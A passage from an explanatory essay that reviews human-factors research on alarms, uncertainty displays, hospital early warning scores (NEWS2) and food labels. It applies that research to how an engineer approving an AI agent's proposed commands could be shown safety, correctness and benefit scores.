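| Fairly low | 4 | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Fairly high | 2 | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Highest | 1 | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |

The values 0.55 and 0.70 merge at the second level, but 0.45 and 0.55, which are closer together, stay in separate bins until the last level. This is because 0.5 is a boundary between bins at every level except the last. A designer who knows that readers will act on a particular threshold could put the boundary there.

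In a crowdsourced experiment by Correll and colleagues, people gave more weight to uncertainty in decision tasks when they used these value-suppressing palettes than when they used ordinary bivariate maps. In Blackwell's terms, such a palette is a garbled version of a bivariate map with the same levels, so an ideal reader can't make better decisions with it than with the map. Real readers may use uncertainty more when the display merges values for them, but they won't always give it the right weight.

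Applying the method to safety scores could do harm. Suppose an agent proposes two commands and, with little evidence about either, estimates a 2% chance of harm for one and 20% for the other. A value-suppressing palette might show both as the same grey square. If harm counts as a loss of 100 and refusing as a loss of 5, the expected losses from allowing the commands are 2 and 20, so the engineer should allow the first and refuse the second, provided that such estimates are calibrated. The grey squares would hide the difference she needs to see. The palette would suit her better if thin evidence always led to the same response, such as sending the agent to look for more.

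### Estimating well and deciding well

A chart of uncertain outcomes can also include a line for the average, much as a report to an overseer can add a summary to its details. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested whether such a line helps. Participants recruited online managed an imaginary sports team. Each chart showed how many points the team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player, and decided whether to pay $1 million for him in the hope of winning a $3.17 million award.

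Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of winning the award. Paying for him was worthwhile only if he raised that chance by more than 1/3.17, or about 32 percentage points. In the researchers' model, this meant that the team would score more with him than without him at least 74% of the time. The researchers could therefore check each decision against a correct answer, separately from each estimate.

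The experiment used four kinds of chart: intervals that contained 95% of the outcomes, smooth curves, animations of possible outcomes, and plots of twenty dots in which each dot stood for a 5% chance. Each participant saw one kind, with the average marked in half the trials. Marking the average had almost no effect on estimates but made decisions slightly worse in most cases. The dot plots led to the least biased estimates, but not the least biased decisions. Most participants said they judged by the distance between the two sets of outcomes and ignored how spread out each set was. A prominent summary could distract an overseer from the details in the same way, although the effects in this experiment were small.

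Most research on uncertainty displays would not have detected the difference between estimating and deciding. *In Pursuit of Error*, by Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, reviewed 86 evaluations from 1987 to 2018 and divided them into 372 combinations of research aim, measure and analysis. About 65% of these concerned performance, which researchers judged more often by accuracy than by the quality of decisions. Another 18% concerned users' preferences or satisfaction. Hullman and colleagues recommend more decision-based tests and comparison groups that see no uncertainty or see it only as text. The combat experiments show why a text group matters, since telling participants the device's reliability was enough to make their reliance appropriate.

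### Several estimates of one place

In other tasks, people must combine several uncertain estimates of the same thing. *Practice with uncertainty integration improves performance on a qualitatively different task* (Files, Oiknine and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 378 people chose where to drop a supply package on a virtual sand table, a three-dimensional model of terrain. Each person made some choices from two independent estimates of the best location and others from four. Some people saw each estimate as a cloud of dots, and others as a pair of ellipses that enclosed 50% and 95% of the probability.

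The best answer is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates. In one dimension, each estimate's weight is 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If one source puts the target at 0 km with a standard deviation of 1 km, and another puts it at 10 km with a standard deviation of 2 km, their weights are 1 and 0.25. The best guess is then (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/1.25 = 2 km. Someone who ignored the spreads would choose 5 km. On the sand table the same calculation is harder, because an estimate can be precise from north to south but vague from east to west.

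Two thirds of the participants first practised, with feedback, on flat, abstract displays of two or three estimates. Practice made people faster on the sand table, but not more accurate. They were faster even with four estimates and when they had practised with the other kind of graphic. Overseers who practise with a display may therefore make decisions faster but no more accurately. The ellipses generally worked as well as the dots or better. Files and colleagues describe the study as exploratory because they did not register their plans in advance.

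### Qualifiers and separate outcomes

In the combat and map experiments, one quantity qualifies another. The reliability of an identification device matters only because it helps the soldier judge who is in front of her, and the uncertainty on a map matters only because it shows how far to trust the mapped value. A confidence figure beside AI advice has the same role. On the sand table, all the estimates concern a single location. In each case, everything on the display helps to answer one question about the world.

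Safety, correctness and user benefit are separate questions. The engineer cannot average her scores for them as Files and colleagues' participants averaged locations, because a high score for correctness is not evidence that the user wanted the deletion. She also cannot merge the scores into one probability without losing information. The device's signal and its reliability can be merged without loss, at least when the soldier also knows how common enemies are. "Unknown" and "80% of transponders work" then become an 83% chance of an enemy. Gardony and colleagues' bar showed such a merged figure. The engineer can combine her three scores into one figure for her decision only after someone has decided how bad each failure would be.

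The finding in favour of integrated displays therefore applies most directly within a single dimension. The agent that proposed to delete the old records gave an 85% chance that doing so was safe. It might have reached that figure before or after searching the company's code for programs that read the table. A calibrated 85% implies the same expected loss from harm either way, but the engineer has more reason to ask for a search if the agent hasn't done one. So "85%" and "code not yet searched" belong in the same object on an approval screen. The combat experiments don't show whether that object should also contain the scores for correctness and user benefit.

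## Alarms that show how likely and how serious a hazard is

A score on a screen helps the engineer only while she is looking at it. If the agent works for hours while she does something else, it needs a way to call her back, usually an alarm. A simple alarm reduces an estimate to yes or no, so it discards even more information than a summary score does. For decades, researchers have studied how people respond to alarms, and some have tried to restore some of the lost information.

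### One threshold and two kinds of error

Suppose the agent calculates a danger score for every action before running it, and an alarm sounds whenever the score passes a threshold. Dangerous actions tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. As in the combat experiments, an alarm is a hit if the action is dangerous and a false alarm if it is safe. A dangerous action that stays below the threshold is a miss. Lowering the threshold gives more hits but also more false alarms. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the developer needs a score that separates dangerous actions from safe ones better, which means a higher d′.

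Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, and an alarm catches 90% of the dangerous actions but also goes off on 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. The alarm goes off for 90 of the dangerous actions and 495 of the safe ones, so only 90 of 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. This share is called the alarm's informativeness, or positive predictive value. As with the combat device, it depends partly on how common danger is. If 10% of actions were dangerous, 67% of the same alarm's warnings would be correct.

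Silence from this alarm is much more reliable. Only 10 of the 9,415 actions it doesn't flag are dangerous, so silence is correct 99.9% of the time.

The developer could raise the threshold until half the alarms were real. If the scores of safe and dangerous actions follow normal curves with the same spread, this alarm has a d′ of about 2.9 and would catch only about 68% of dangerous actions at the new threshold. About 32 of the 100 dangerous actions would then go ahead without an alarm, instead of 10.

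### What separate alarms cost

An agent that reports safety, correctness and user benefit separately might also have an alarm for each. If each alarm sounds on 5% of the actions that have nothing wrong with them, and the false alarms are independent, at least one will sound on 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of those actions. (The figure would be 5% if the false alarms always coincided and 15% if they never did.) Each alarm is as informative as it would be alone, but the engineer is interrupted needlessly almost three times as often as with a single alarm.

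To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, the developer has to cut each alarm's rate to about 1.7%. With the same d′ of 2.9, each alarm then catches about 79% of the failures in its dimension instead of 90%, so misses roughly double.

This is a reason not to use three separate triggers, but the agent could still show three separate scores, since a score on a screen doesn't interrupt anyone. The agent could have a single alarm that sounds when an action's expected loss passes some limit, with a message that names the dimension responsible. The developer would then need to set only one threshold.

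### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance is staying at ease when it is silent, which is narrower than the word's meaning in the rest of the literature on AI advice. In principle, compliance should depend on how often there is a real hazard when the alarm sounds, and reliance on how often there is none when it is silent.

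With the alarm described above, the engineer should stay at ease while it is silent and treat each alarm as a 15% chance of danger. Suppose missing a danger is a loss of 100 units. Ignoring an alarm then has an expected loss of 15 units, so she should check every time if the effort of a check counts as 1 unit, and ignore every alarm if it counts as 20. When alarms are identical and she has no other information, she gains nothing by answering some and ignoring others.

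Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If three quarters of the alarms were real, they answered roughly three quarters of them. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none. If ignoring a real alarm is as bad as answering a false one, matching is worse than always answering an alarm that is usually real. For an alarm that is right 75% of the time, someone who always answers makes the right choice 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for someone who answers a random three quarters of the alarms.

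Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more mixed results. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They used mental arithmetic to order supplies and decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had marked as faulty, which they could not inspect. Five groups had alarms that were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. By the second block of trials, students responded to about 16% of alarms in the 10% group and nearly all in the 70% and 90% groups.

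The average response rates for the less reliable alarms resembled matching but combined very different habits. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered only some, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring such alarms was a sensible strategy in this experiment, because students lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake and had more time for the arithmetic if they ignored the alarms. It would be a poor strategy for an engineer who loses a hundred times as much from a missed danger as from a needless check.

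In three further experiments, students ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the raw data behind an alarm before responding. This held even when checking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks made a difference. An engineer who can open the evidence for an alarm with one click is therefore less likely to dismiss it without checking, at least when she isn't too busy.

False alarms can also make people less willing to rely on an alarm when it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students did a tracking task with a joystick while monitoring a gauge for failures. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Another group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both alarms were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew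 which kind of error to expect. Those with many false alarms were worse at detecting failures (a d′ of 2.04 against 2.61). They also tracked less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. They were apparently still watching the gauge, although their alarm never missed a failure.

The same asymmetry appeared with alarms that made both kinds of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred pictures, with a red or green light as a hint. Whether the green light was right 75% or 95% of the time had no detectable effect on how much students followed the red light. But when the red light was right only 75% of the time, students did not use the green light, which was right 90% of the time. In every group, students would have done better by ignoring the pictures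 and following the lights.

Developers often set a safety alarm's threshold low so that people can trust that there is no hazard when it is silent. These results suggest that the resulting false alarms may destroy that trust. But each experiment used a single alarm, so the experiments don't show whether false alarms about correctness would also make an engineer distrust a silent safety alarm.

### Adding levels

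A likelihood alarm has at least two thresholds, and its levels show how probable the hazard is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed and tested the idea in 1988. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that the experiment found no effect on a tracking task that participants did at the same time, but that the alarm helped them respond to the hazards when tracking was hard. The experiment had only four participants, so it could do little more than suggest that the idea was worth pursuing.

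Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, tested alarms that show how likely a hazard is, in a setting where hazards were rare. Thirty students did simulated flight tasks while an alarm system monitored two engines. Each half-hour session had 18 true alarms and 82 false ones. In one session, all 100 looked and sounded alike. In the other, 16 were red, with the word "DANGER" and a high tone, and 14 of those were true. The remaining 84 were yellow, with the word "WARNING", and only 4 were true. To answer an alarm, a student had to leave the flight tasks and look up the engines' oil temperature and pressure.

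When the alarms were all alike, students answered 56% of the true ones and 54% of the false ones. With two kinds of alarm, they answered 80% of the true ones and 27% of the false ones, so they caught more problems with fewer interruptions. The improvement for true alarms was larger when the workload was high. These rates imply that students answered about 96% of red alarms and 25% of yellow ones, and so ignored about three of the four real problems that the system had marked yellow.

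Showing how likely a hazard is helps less when most alarms are real. In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) gave 40 students similar flight tasks. When the probability of an engine malfunction was 10%, adding likelihood levels to the alarm raised students' accuracy from 0.51 to 0.77, on a scale where someone who answers every alarm scores 0.50. When the probability was 90%, accuracy was 0.50 with or without likelihood levels, because students answered nearly every alarm.

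Adding a third level of alert might improve an alarm further. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared systems with one, two and three levels of alert, using 44 students in the same simulated plant. Out of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Every system produced 68 alerts and differed only in how it divided them into levels. The table shows the average number of alerts that students answered. The number of real faults is calculated from the reliability of each level and rounded.

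| System | Alert | Number | Real faults | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level of alert | Red | 68 | 29 (43%) | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 14 (88%) | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 (29%) | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 (88%) | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 (50%) | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 (18%) | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with three levels of alert and the most with one. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the systems. Students could not tell true from false alerts of the same colour, so the table implies that on average they repaired about 16 real faults with one level, 17 or 18 with two, and 20 with three. With about 15 students per system, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of that size.

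Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students using a system with three levels answered most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, in effect treating it as a simple alarm with a higher threshold. A later experiment with 60 students at the same Berlin university therefore added a simple alarm that went off only at or above the amber threshold. Its users missed fewer faults than the users of any other system. The alarm itself failed to flag more faults than the others did, but its users answered every alarm, which more than compensated.

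These students lost as many points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, so their best choice was to ignore an alert that was right 18% of the time. With the engineer's losses, ignoring it would be a serious mistake. If harm counts as 100 and a check as 1, ignoring such an alert has an expected loss of 18, compared with 1 for checking. A developer who adds a yellow level for unlikely but real dangers should expect many overseers to treat it as green.

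Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a middle level to alerts. In each of two experiments, twelve student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible conflicts. The alerts had either two levels or three, with the middle one for borderline cases. In the first experiment, the middle level made tracking slightly worse, with an average error of 282 for three levels and 265 for two. In the second, it slowed pilots' responses when the alerts were visual and tracking was hard. The design may explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. The middle level marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, on either side of the three-mile limit, so it showed closeness to a boundary instead of a known probability. The pilots could also see the other aircraft and judge for themselves.

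The two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe also differed in their thresholds. The first had equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and the second, with a lower threshold, had four false alarms for each miss. Pilots detected conflicts better in the second experiment (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and tracked more accurately. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms did much harm in their gauge experiment, but only 56% of the alerts from that alarm were real, compared with about 70% in the second cockpit experiment. The students studied by Manzey and colleagues also complied with nearly all alarms once 70% were real. It probably matters more how informative an alarm is than whether most of its errors are false alarms or misses.

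### Hospital wards and control rooms

Few real alarms come near 70%. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, reviewed research on hospital alarms and found that informativeness consistently ranged from 1% to 20%. Their definition is slightly stricter than the usual one, because to count as informative an alarm has to convey a specific event and how much of a hazard it is. The 15% from the example above would be typical of a hospital, even though that alarm catches 90% of dangers.

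In 2014 Drew and colleagues reported that monitors for 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, including about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Hospital staff can develop alarm fatigue, which means that they respond late to such alarms or stop responding. Developers who approve one agent command after another can develop something similar.

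Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce found that informativeness was the factor most often associated with poor responses to alarms, and that research did not support the total alarm rate as a direct cause. They recommend that hospitals measure informativeness before they consider other causes. A hospital that silenced true and false alarms in equal proportion would reduce the noise, but the remaining alarms would be no more likely to be true.

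Process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, limit the rate of alarms, partly because a serious accident can set off many at once. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators always had at least 52 lit alarms in front of them, according to a supervisor's later testimony. The main guidance for the process industries today comes from the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191. Their benchmarks treat an average of about 150 alarms a day for each operator, or roughly one every ten minutes, as acceptable, and about 300 a day as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood. Both documents also recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

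An agent with three independent alarms, each of which goes off falsely on 5% of actions, would use up most of that allowance by itself. If it took 1,000 actions a day and nothing was wrong with any of them, it would interrupt its overseer about 143 times. Dealing with such interruptions is a control room operator's main job, but an engineer has other work to do. The industrial limits and the hospital findings are compatible, since people may leave alarms unanswered either because they don't have time for them all or because too many have been false.

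Engineers set the priority of an industrial alarm by how bad the consequences would be if nobody acted and how much time the operator has to act. The priority doesn't show how likely the alarm is to be real, so an alarm about a possible explosion can have high priority even when most such alarms turn out to be false.

Hospitals have applied the same idea to drug interactions. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another the patient takes, the ordering software displays an alert. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of interactions. One sorted the alerts into tiers by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%.

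At the hospital with tiers, doctors could not place the order until they cancelled one of the two drugs, so the 100% doesn't show that they chose to comply. The comparison for moderately severe alerts, 29% against 10%, is more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override them. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and accepting an alert isn't always right for the patient.

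### Likely or serious

The levels in the Berlin and flight experiments represented likelihood, while the industrial priorities and drug tiers represent severity. Likelihood and severity can rank the same hazards in opposite orders. Suppose an agent proposes one command with a 2% chance of harm, which counts as a loss of 100, and another with a 60% chance of an error, which counts as a loss of 1. A likelihood alarm would show the second command in red and the first in green or not at all. A severity alarm would do the reverse. If a check counts as a loss of 1 and would reveal any problem, the engineer should check the first command, which has an expected loss of 2, and let the second run, because its expected loss is only 0.6.

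Ranking by severity alone gives the right order in this case, but it can also fail. If the first command had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, its expected loss would be only 0.1, but an alarm that ignored likelihood would still interrupt her. Many of an agent's routine commands could do great harm in unlikely circumstances, so such an alarm would soon become as uninformative as those on hospital wards.

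Expected loss combines likelihood and severity, so it is a better basis for deciding when to interrupt her and how insistently. But as with the totals for actions A and B, she can't see from it what to check. The alarm's level could therefore depend on expected loss, while a line of text gives the likelihood and the severity separately, such as "2% chance of deleting records that another program needs".

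In the experiment by Bustamante and Bliss, the red "DANGER" signal meant that an alarm was probably true, but an overseer could easily take it to mean that the consequences would be severe. The experimenters told the students how reliable each kind of alarm was, so they didn't have to guess. An engineer who sees a red approval prompt for the first time also needs to be told what the colour means.

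A developer can also use severity to decide how to divide a limited number of false alarms among separate channels. With an equal split of the 5%, each of the three alarms caught about 79% of failures. The developer could instead keep the total at about 5% but allow the safety alarm a false-alarm rate of 4% and the other two 0.5% each. The safety alarm would then catch 88% of dangers, while the alarms for correctness and user benefit would each catch about 64% of failures. This is a much better use of the engineer's attention if harm is a hundred times as bad as an error and not much rarer.

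All this depends on accurate probability estimates, and errors matter most when the possible loss is large. If the possible loss is 100 and the agent estimates a 2% chance of harm when the true chance is 4%, its expected loss is too low by 2, twice the loss assigned to a check. If the possible loss is 1, the same mistake changes the expected loss by only 0.02. For a few catastrophic, irreversible actions, a developer may do better to require approval whatever the estimated likelihood of harm, much as the hospital with tiers did for its most dangerous drug combinations. The list of such actions has to stay short, or these prompts will become routine too.

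## One grade or several: hospital scores and food labels

Nurses on hospital wards in the United Kingdom convert each patient's vital signs into points on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The points add up to a single total, but one extreme reading can override it. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current version, NEWS2.

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
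|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
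| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The nurse adds up the points to get a total between 0 and 20. (Patients with a certain kind of chronic breathing failure are scored on a separate scale for oxygen saturation.) If the total is between 1 and 4, a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to involve anyone else. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

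### Two patients with a total of 3

Suppose a woman on the ward has become confused, but her other readings are normal. She scores 3. Another patient is alert, but he has a pulse of 95, a temperature of 38.5 °C and an oxygen saturation of 95%. He scores one point for each of these readings, so his total is also 3.

Under NEWS2, a score of 3 for any one sign triggers an urgent review, so the woman gets one even though her total alone would call for the same response as the man's. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) also requires staff to measure her vital signs at least every hour, while every four to six hours is enough for the man.

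Without this extra rule, no single reading in NEWS2 could trigger an urgent review, however extreme it was, because a review takes 5 points and no sign can contribute more than 3. Expected loss has no such ceiling. If harm counts as a loss of 100, a 10% chance of harm adds 10 to the total, which is more than the loss of 5 from refusing the action. An agent that graded each dimension from 0 to 3 and added up the grades would need a similar override, unlike one that reported expected loss using calibrated probabilities.

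Looking only for extreme signs can also miss an emergency. A patient who is breathing 22 times a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 92% on extra oxygen, a blood pressure of 95, a pulse of 120 and a temperature of 39.2 °C, scores 2 on six of the seven lines. The total is 12, far above the emergency threshold, although no sign scores 3. The Royal College of Physicians considers this possibility a fundamental objection to systems that rely on single signs.

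### What the extra trigger catches

The original NEWS, published in 2012, treated a score of 3 on any single measurement as no less urgent than a total score of 5. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, tested this on 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. They checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or had an unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours of each set.

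The risk roughly doubled with each extra point on the total. Patients like the woman, with a total of 3 from one sign, seemed to be at somewhat higher risk than patients like the man, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their odds of a bad outcome were about a quarter of those for patients with a total of 5.

A rule based on the total score alone would have triggered 220 calls to a doctor a day and caught 2.99 bad outcomes a day, counting an outcome as caught if at least one call came in the 24 hours before it. Adding the single-sign trigger would have raised these figures to 307 calls and 3.08 outcomes, or 40% more calls for 3% more outcomes caught. Each extra outcome caught would have taken roughly 1,000 extra calls, compared with about 74 calls for each outcome caught by the total alone.

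The extra trigger adds so little partly because nurses measure patients repeatedly. When Jarvis and colleagues used one randomly chosen set of readings from each stay, the total identified 70.5% of outcomes, and the extra trigger raised this to 75.2%. With all the readings, the total identified 93.6%, presumably because many patients who were getting worse reached 5 at a later measurement. If the agent is about to delete a database, the engineer can't wait for a later measurement, so the single-set figures are closer to her situation.

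Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, used the first score of each day for patients at a large Birmingham hospital. Totals of 5 or more produced 13,793 alerts and caught 268 of 580 deaths and intensive care admissions. Adding the single-sign trigger raised this to 21,833 alerts and 288 outcomes caught, or about 400 extra alerts for each extra outcome. Lowering the threshold to 4 instead would have produced 26,484 alerts and caught 318 outcomes, or about 250 extra alerts for each extra outcome. A hospital willing to accept more alerts might therefore do better to lower the threshold than to add the single-sign trigger, though this comparison rests on only 20 extra outcomes for the trigger and 50 for the lower threshold.

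The trade-off was less lopsided among 511 frail patients in Belgium, whose median age was 85. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, found that adding the single-sign trigger to NEWS raised alerts from 523 to 879 and sensitivity from 30% to 36%. The share of correct alerts fell from 37% to 26%. Both shares of correct alerts are high because the study counted urgent treatments, such as antibiotics or oxygen, as signs of deterioration.

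Baeyens and colleagues designed their own score for frail patients. They recommend that when a single sign is extreme, a nurse should immediately measure all the vital signs again, without automatically calling a doctor. Similarly, if one component score looked bad but the expected loss was below the limit for an alarm, an agent could run a low-effort check before interrupting anyone.

Some evidence favours single signs. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* covered 1,586 emergency patients in the two most urgent categories. A system based on single signs was more strongly associated with death than any NEWS2 threshold, but neither the system nor the thresholds predicted death well (AUROCs were below 0.7). Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, report that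 their American hospital's single-sign system outperformed NEWS. They attribute this partly to a lower threshold for calling the emergency team, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using single signs from the effect of calling the team more readily.

### Staff who look behind the total

After the Portsmouth results, the Royal College of Physicians stopped treating a single score of 3 as equal to a total of 5, but it kept the urgent review. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, kept a form of the rule for patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its *Evaluating risk* advises a high-priority review when one sign scores 3. If the reviewer finds that the infection likely caused that score, NICE advises raising the patient's risk at least one level above the level based on the total,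 which shortens the time limit for giving antibiotics.

NICE's *Rationale and impact* says the committee kept this rule "despite the lack of evidence". The members argued from clinical experience that one very abnormal sign may mean an organ is failing. The total can't show whether that is happening, but a doctor who examines the patient may be able to tell.

In practice, staff also seem to consider the individual scores that make up the total. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied evenings, nights and weekends in the respiratory unit of a Nottingham hospital trust. When the total was 3, staff called for an urgent medical review in 2.8% of cases if one sign scored 3, and in 0.4% if none did. Even when the total was 5, they were three times as likely to call for a review if one sign scored 3.

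Jarvis and colleagues warned that worried staff in Portsmouth might have treated patients with one extreme sign more readily, which would make such signs look less dangerous than they are. The behaviour in Nottingham makes that more plausible, though it doesn't show how large the effect was in Portsmouth.

Staff in Nottingham didn't always follow the threshold either. Only 6.5% of totals of 5 or more led to an urgent review. Reviews of patients with a total of exactly 5 changed the treatment 38% of the time, less often than reviews at lower or higher totals. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff may have requested many of the reviews at 5 because the protocol required it, but requested reviews below 5 because they were concerned about the patient.

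They also found that staff called more often when a patient's need for oxygen was rising. NEWS2 gives 2 points for any extra oxygen, so neither the total nor the points for each sign show whether a patient needs more oxygen than an hour ago. An overseer who checks the components of an agent's summary can miss something similar if those components are already oversimplified.

### Bringing readings together without adding them

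NEWS2 combines several readings into one number. A display can instead show them in a single graphic, so that staff can still see each one. The usual monitors show a number or a curve for each sensor and leave staff to combine them in their heads. *Evaluations of physiological monitoring displays* (Görges and Staggers, 2008) reviewed 31 studies of new displays for operating theatres and intensive care, many of which combined related readings in a graphic.

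With the new displays, participants were faster in 18 of the 31 studies and more accurate in 13 of the 19 that measured accuracy. They reported less mental effort in only 3 of 8. This fits the proximity compatibility principle, because an anaesthetist has to combine several readings to make one diagnosis.

But the benefit depended on the task. Agutter and colleagues found in 2003 that a graphic of heart and circulation readings helped anaesthetists detect a simulated heart attack sooner, but not a severe allergic reaction. In a 2000 study of seven anaesthetists by Blike and colleagues, participants using one graphic found the cause of shock faster but were less accurate at recognising the patient's condition.

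Most of these studies were small. Those that compared separate groups averaged fewer than eight people per group. Twelve of the 31 studies took place at the University of Utah, where Görges and Staggers both worked. The new displays also often replaced numbers with shapes, so the studies can't show how much of the improvement came from bringing the readings together. Görges and Staggers conclude that little is known about why particular designs work.

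### Grades and traffic lights on food

Food labels allow a more direct comparison between one grade and several. The Nutri-Score, which several European countries use, gives a food a single grade from a green A to a red E. Its formula adds points for energy, sugars, saturated fat and salt, and subtracts points for fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables. The British traffic-light label instead gives separate colours for fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt.

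*Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) tested both kinds of label in an online experiment with 12,015 people in 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five. The Nutri-Score improved the rankings most, and traffic lights came second. Serge Hercberg, one of the researchers, had led the development of the Nutri-Score.

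The task favoured a single grade. Participants had to rank foods by overall quality, and the Nutri-Score gives that ranking directly, while people shown traffic-light labels had to work out how much a red for salt should count against a green for sugar. The experiment is good evidence that people find a total easier to use than its parts when the total is what they need.

A shopper whose doctor has told her to cut down on salt needs to know how much salt a food contains. A food with 8 points for salt and none for sugar gets the same Nutri-Score as one with 8 for sugar and none for salt, if they are otherwise alike. The grade can't help her choose between them, but separate colours for salt and sugar can. Similarly, an engineer who has to check that a system meets a minimum for safety needs a separate safety score, not just an overall grade.

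Food labels have much weaker effects in real shops than in online experiments. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues put four kinds of label on 1,266 products in French supermarkets and analysed about 1.7 million purchases (*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, 2021). The Nutri-Score again did best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14%, but the overall nutritional quality of the labelled foods people bought improved by only 2.5%. On average, the labels' effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

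*Effects of Different Types of Front-of-Pack Labelling Information on the Healthiness of Food Purchases* (Neal and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 1,578 shoppers in Australia scanned products with a phone app that showed one of several labels. Neither a single star rating nor traffic lights led to detectably healthier purchases than an ordinary table of nutrients, although participants found the stars easier to understand than the traffic lights. Testing only whether overseers can read a display and answer questions about it could similarly exaggerate its benefits.

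### Measurements and estimates

Vital signs and nutrients are measured quantities. A nurse who counts a pulse of 120 has little doubt about the number but is uncertain what will happen to the patient. When an agent reports an 85% chance that a deletion is safe, the number is itself an estimate of what will happen, and it may be badly calibrated. Studies of NEWS2 and food labels are therefore more useful for deciding how to combine several quantities than for deciding how to show doubt about each one.

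The vital signs are also all evidence about whether the patient is getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians notes that they tend to become abnormal together, so several mild signs can add up to strong evidence. Scores for safety, correctness and user benefit measure separate things, so they don't support each other in this way. The finding that a total score predicts deterioration better than single signs is therefore weak evidence for using an average that can hide a low safety score.

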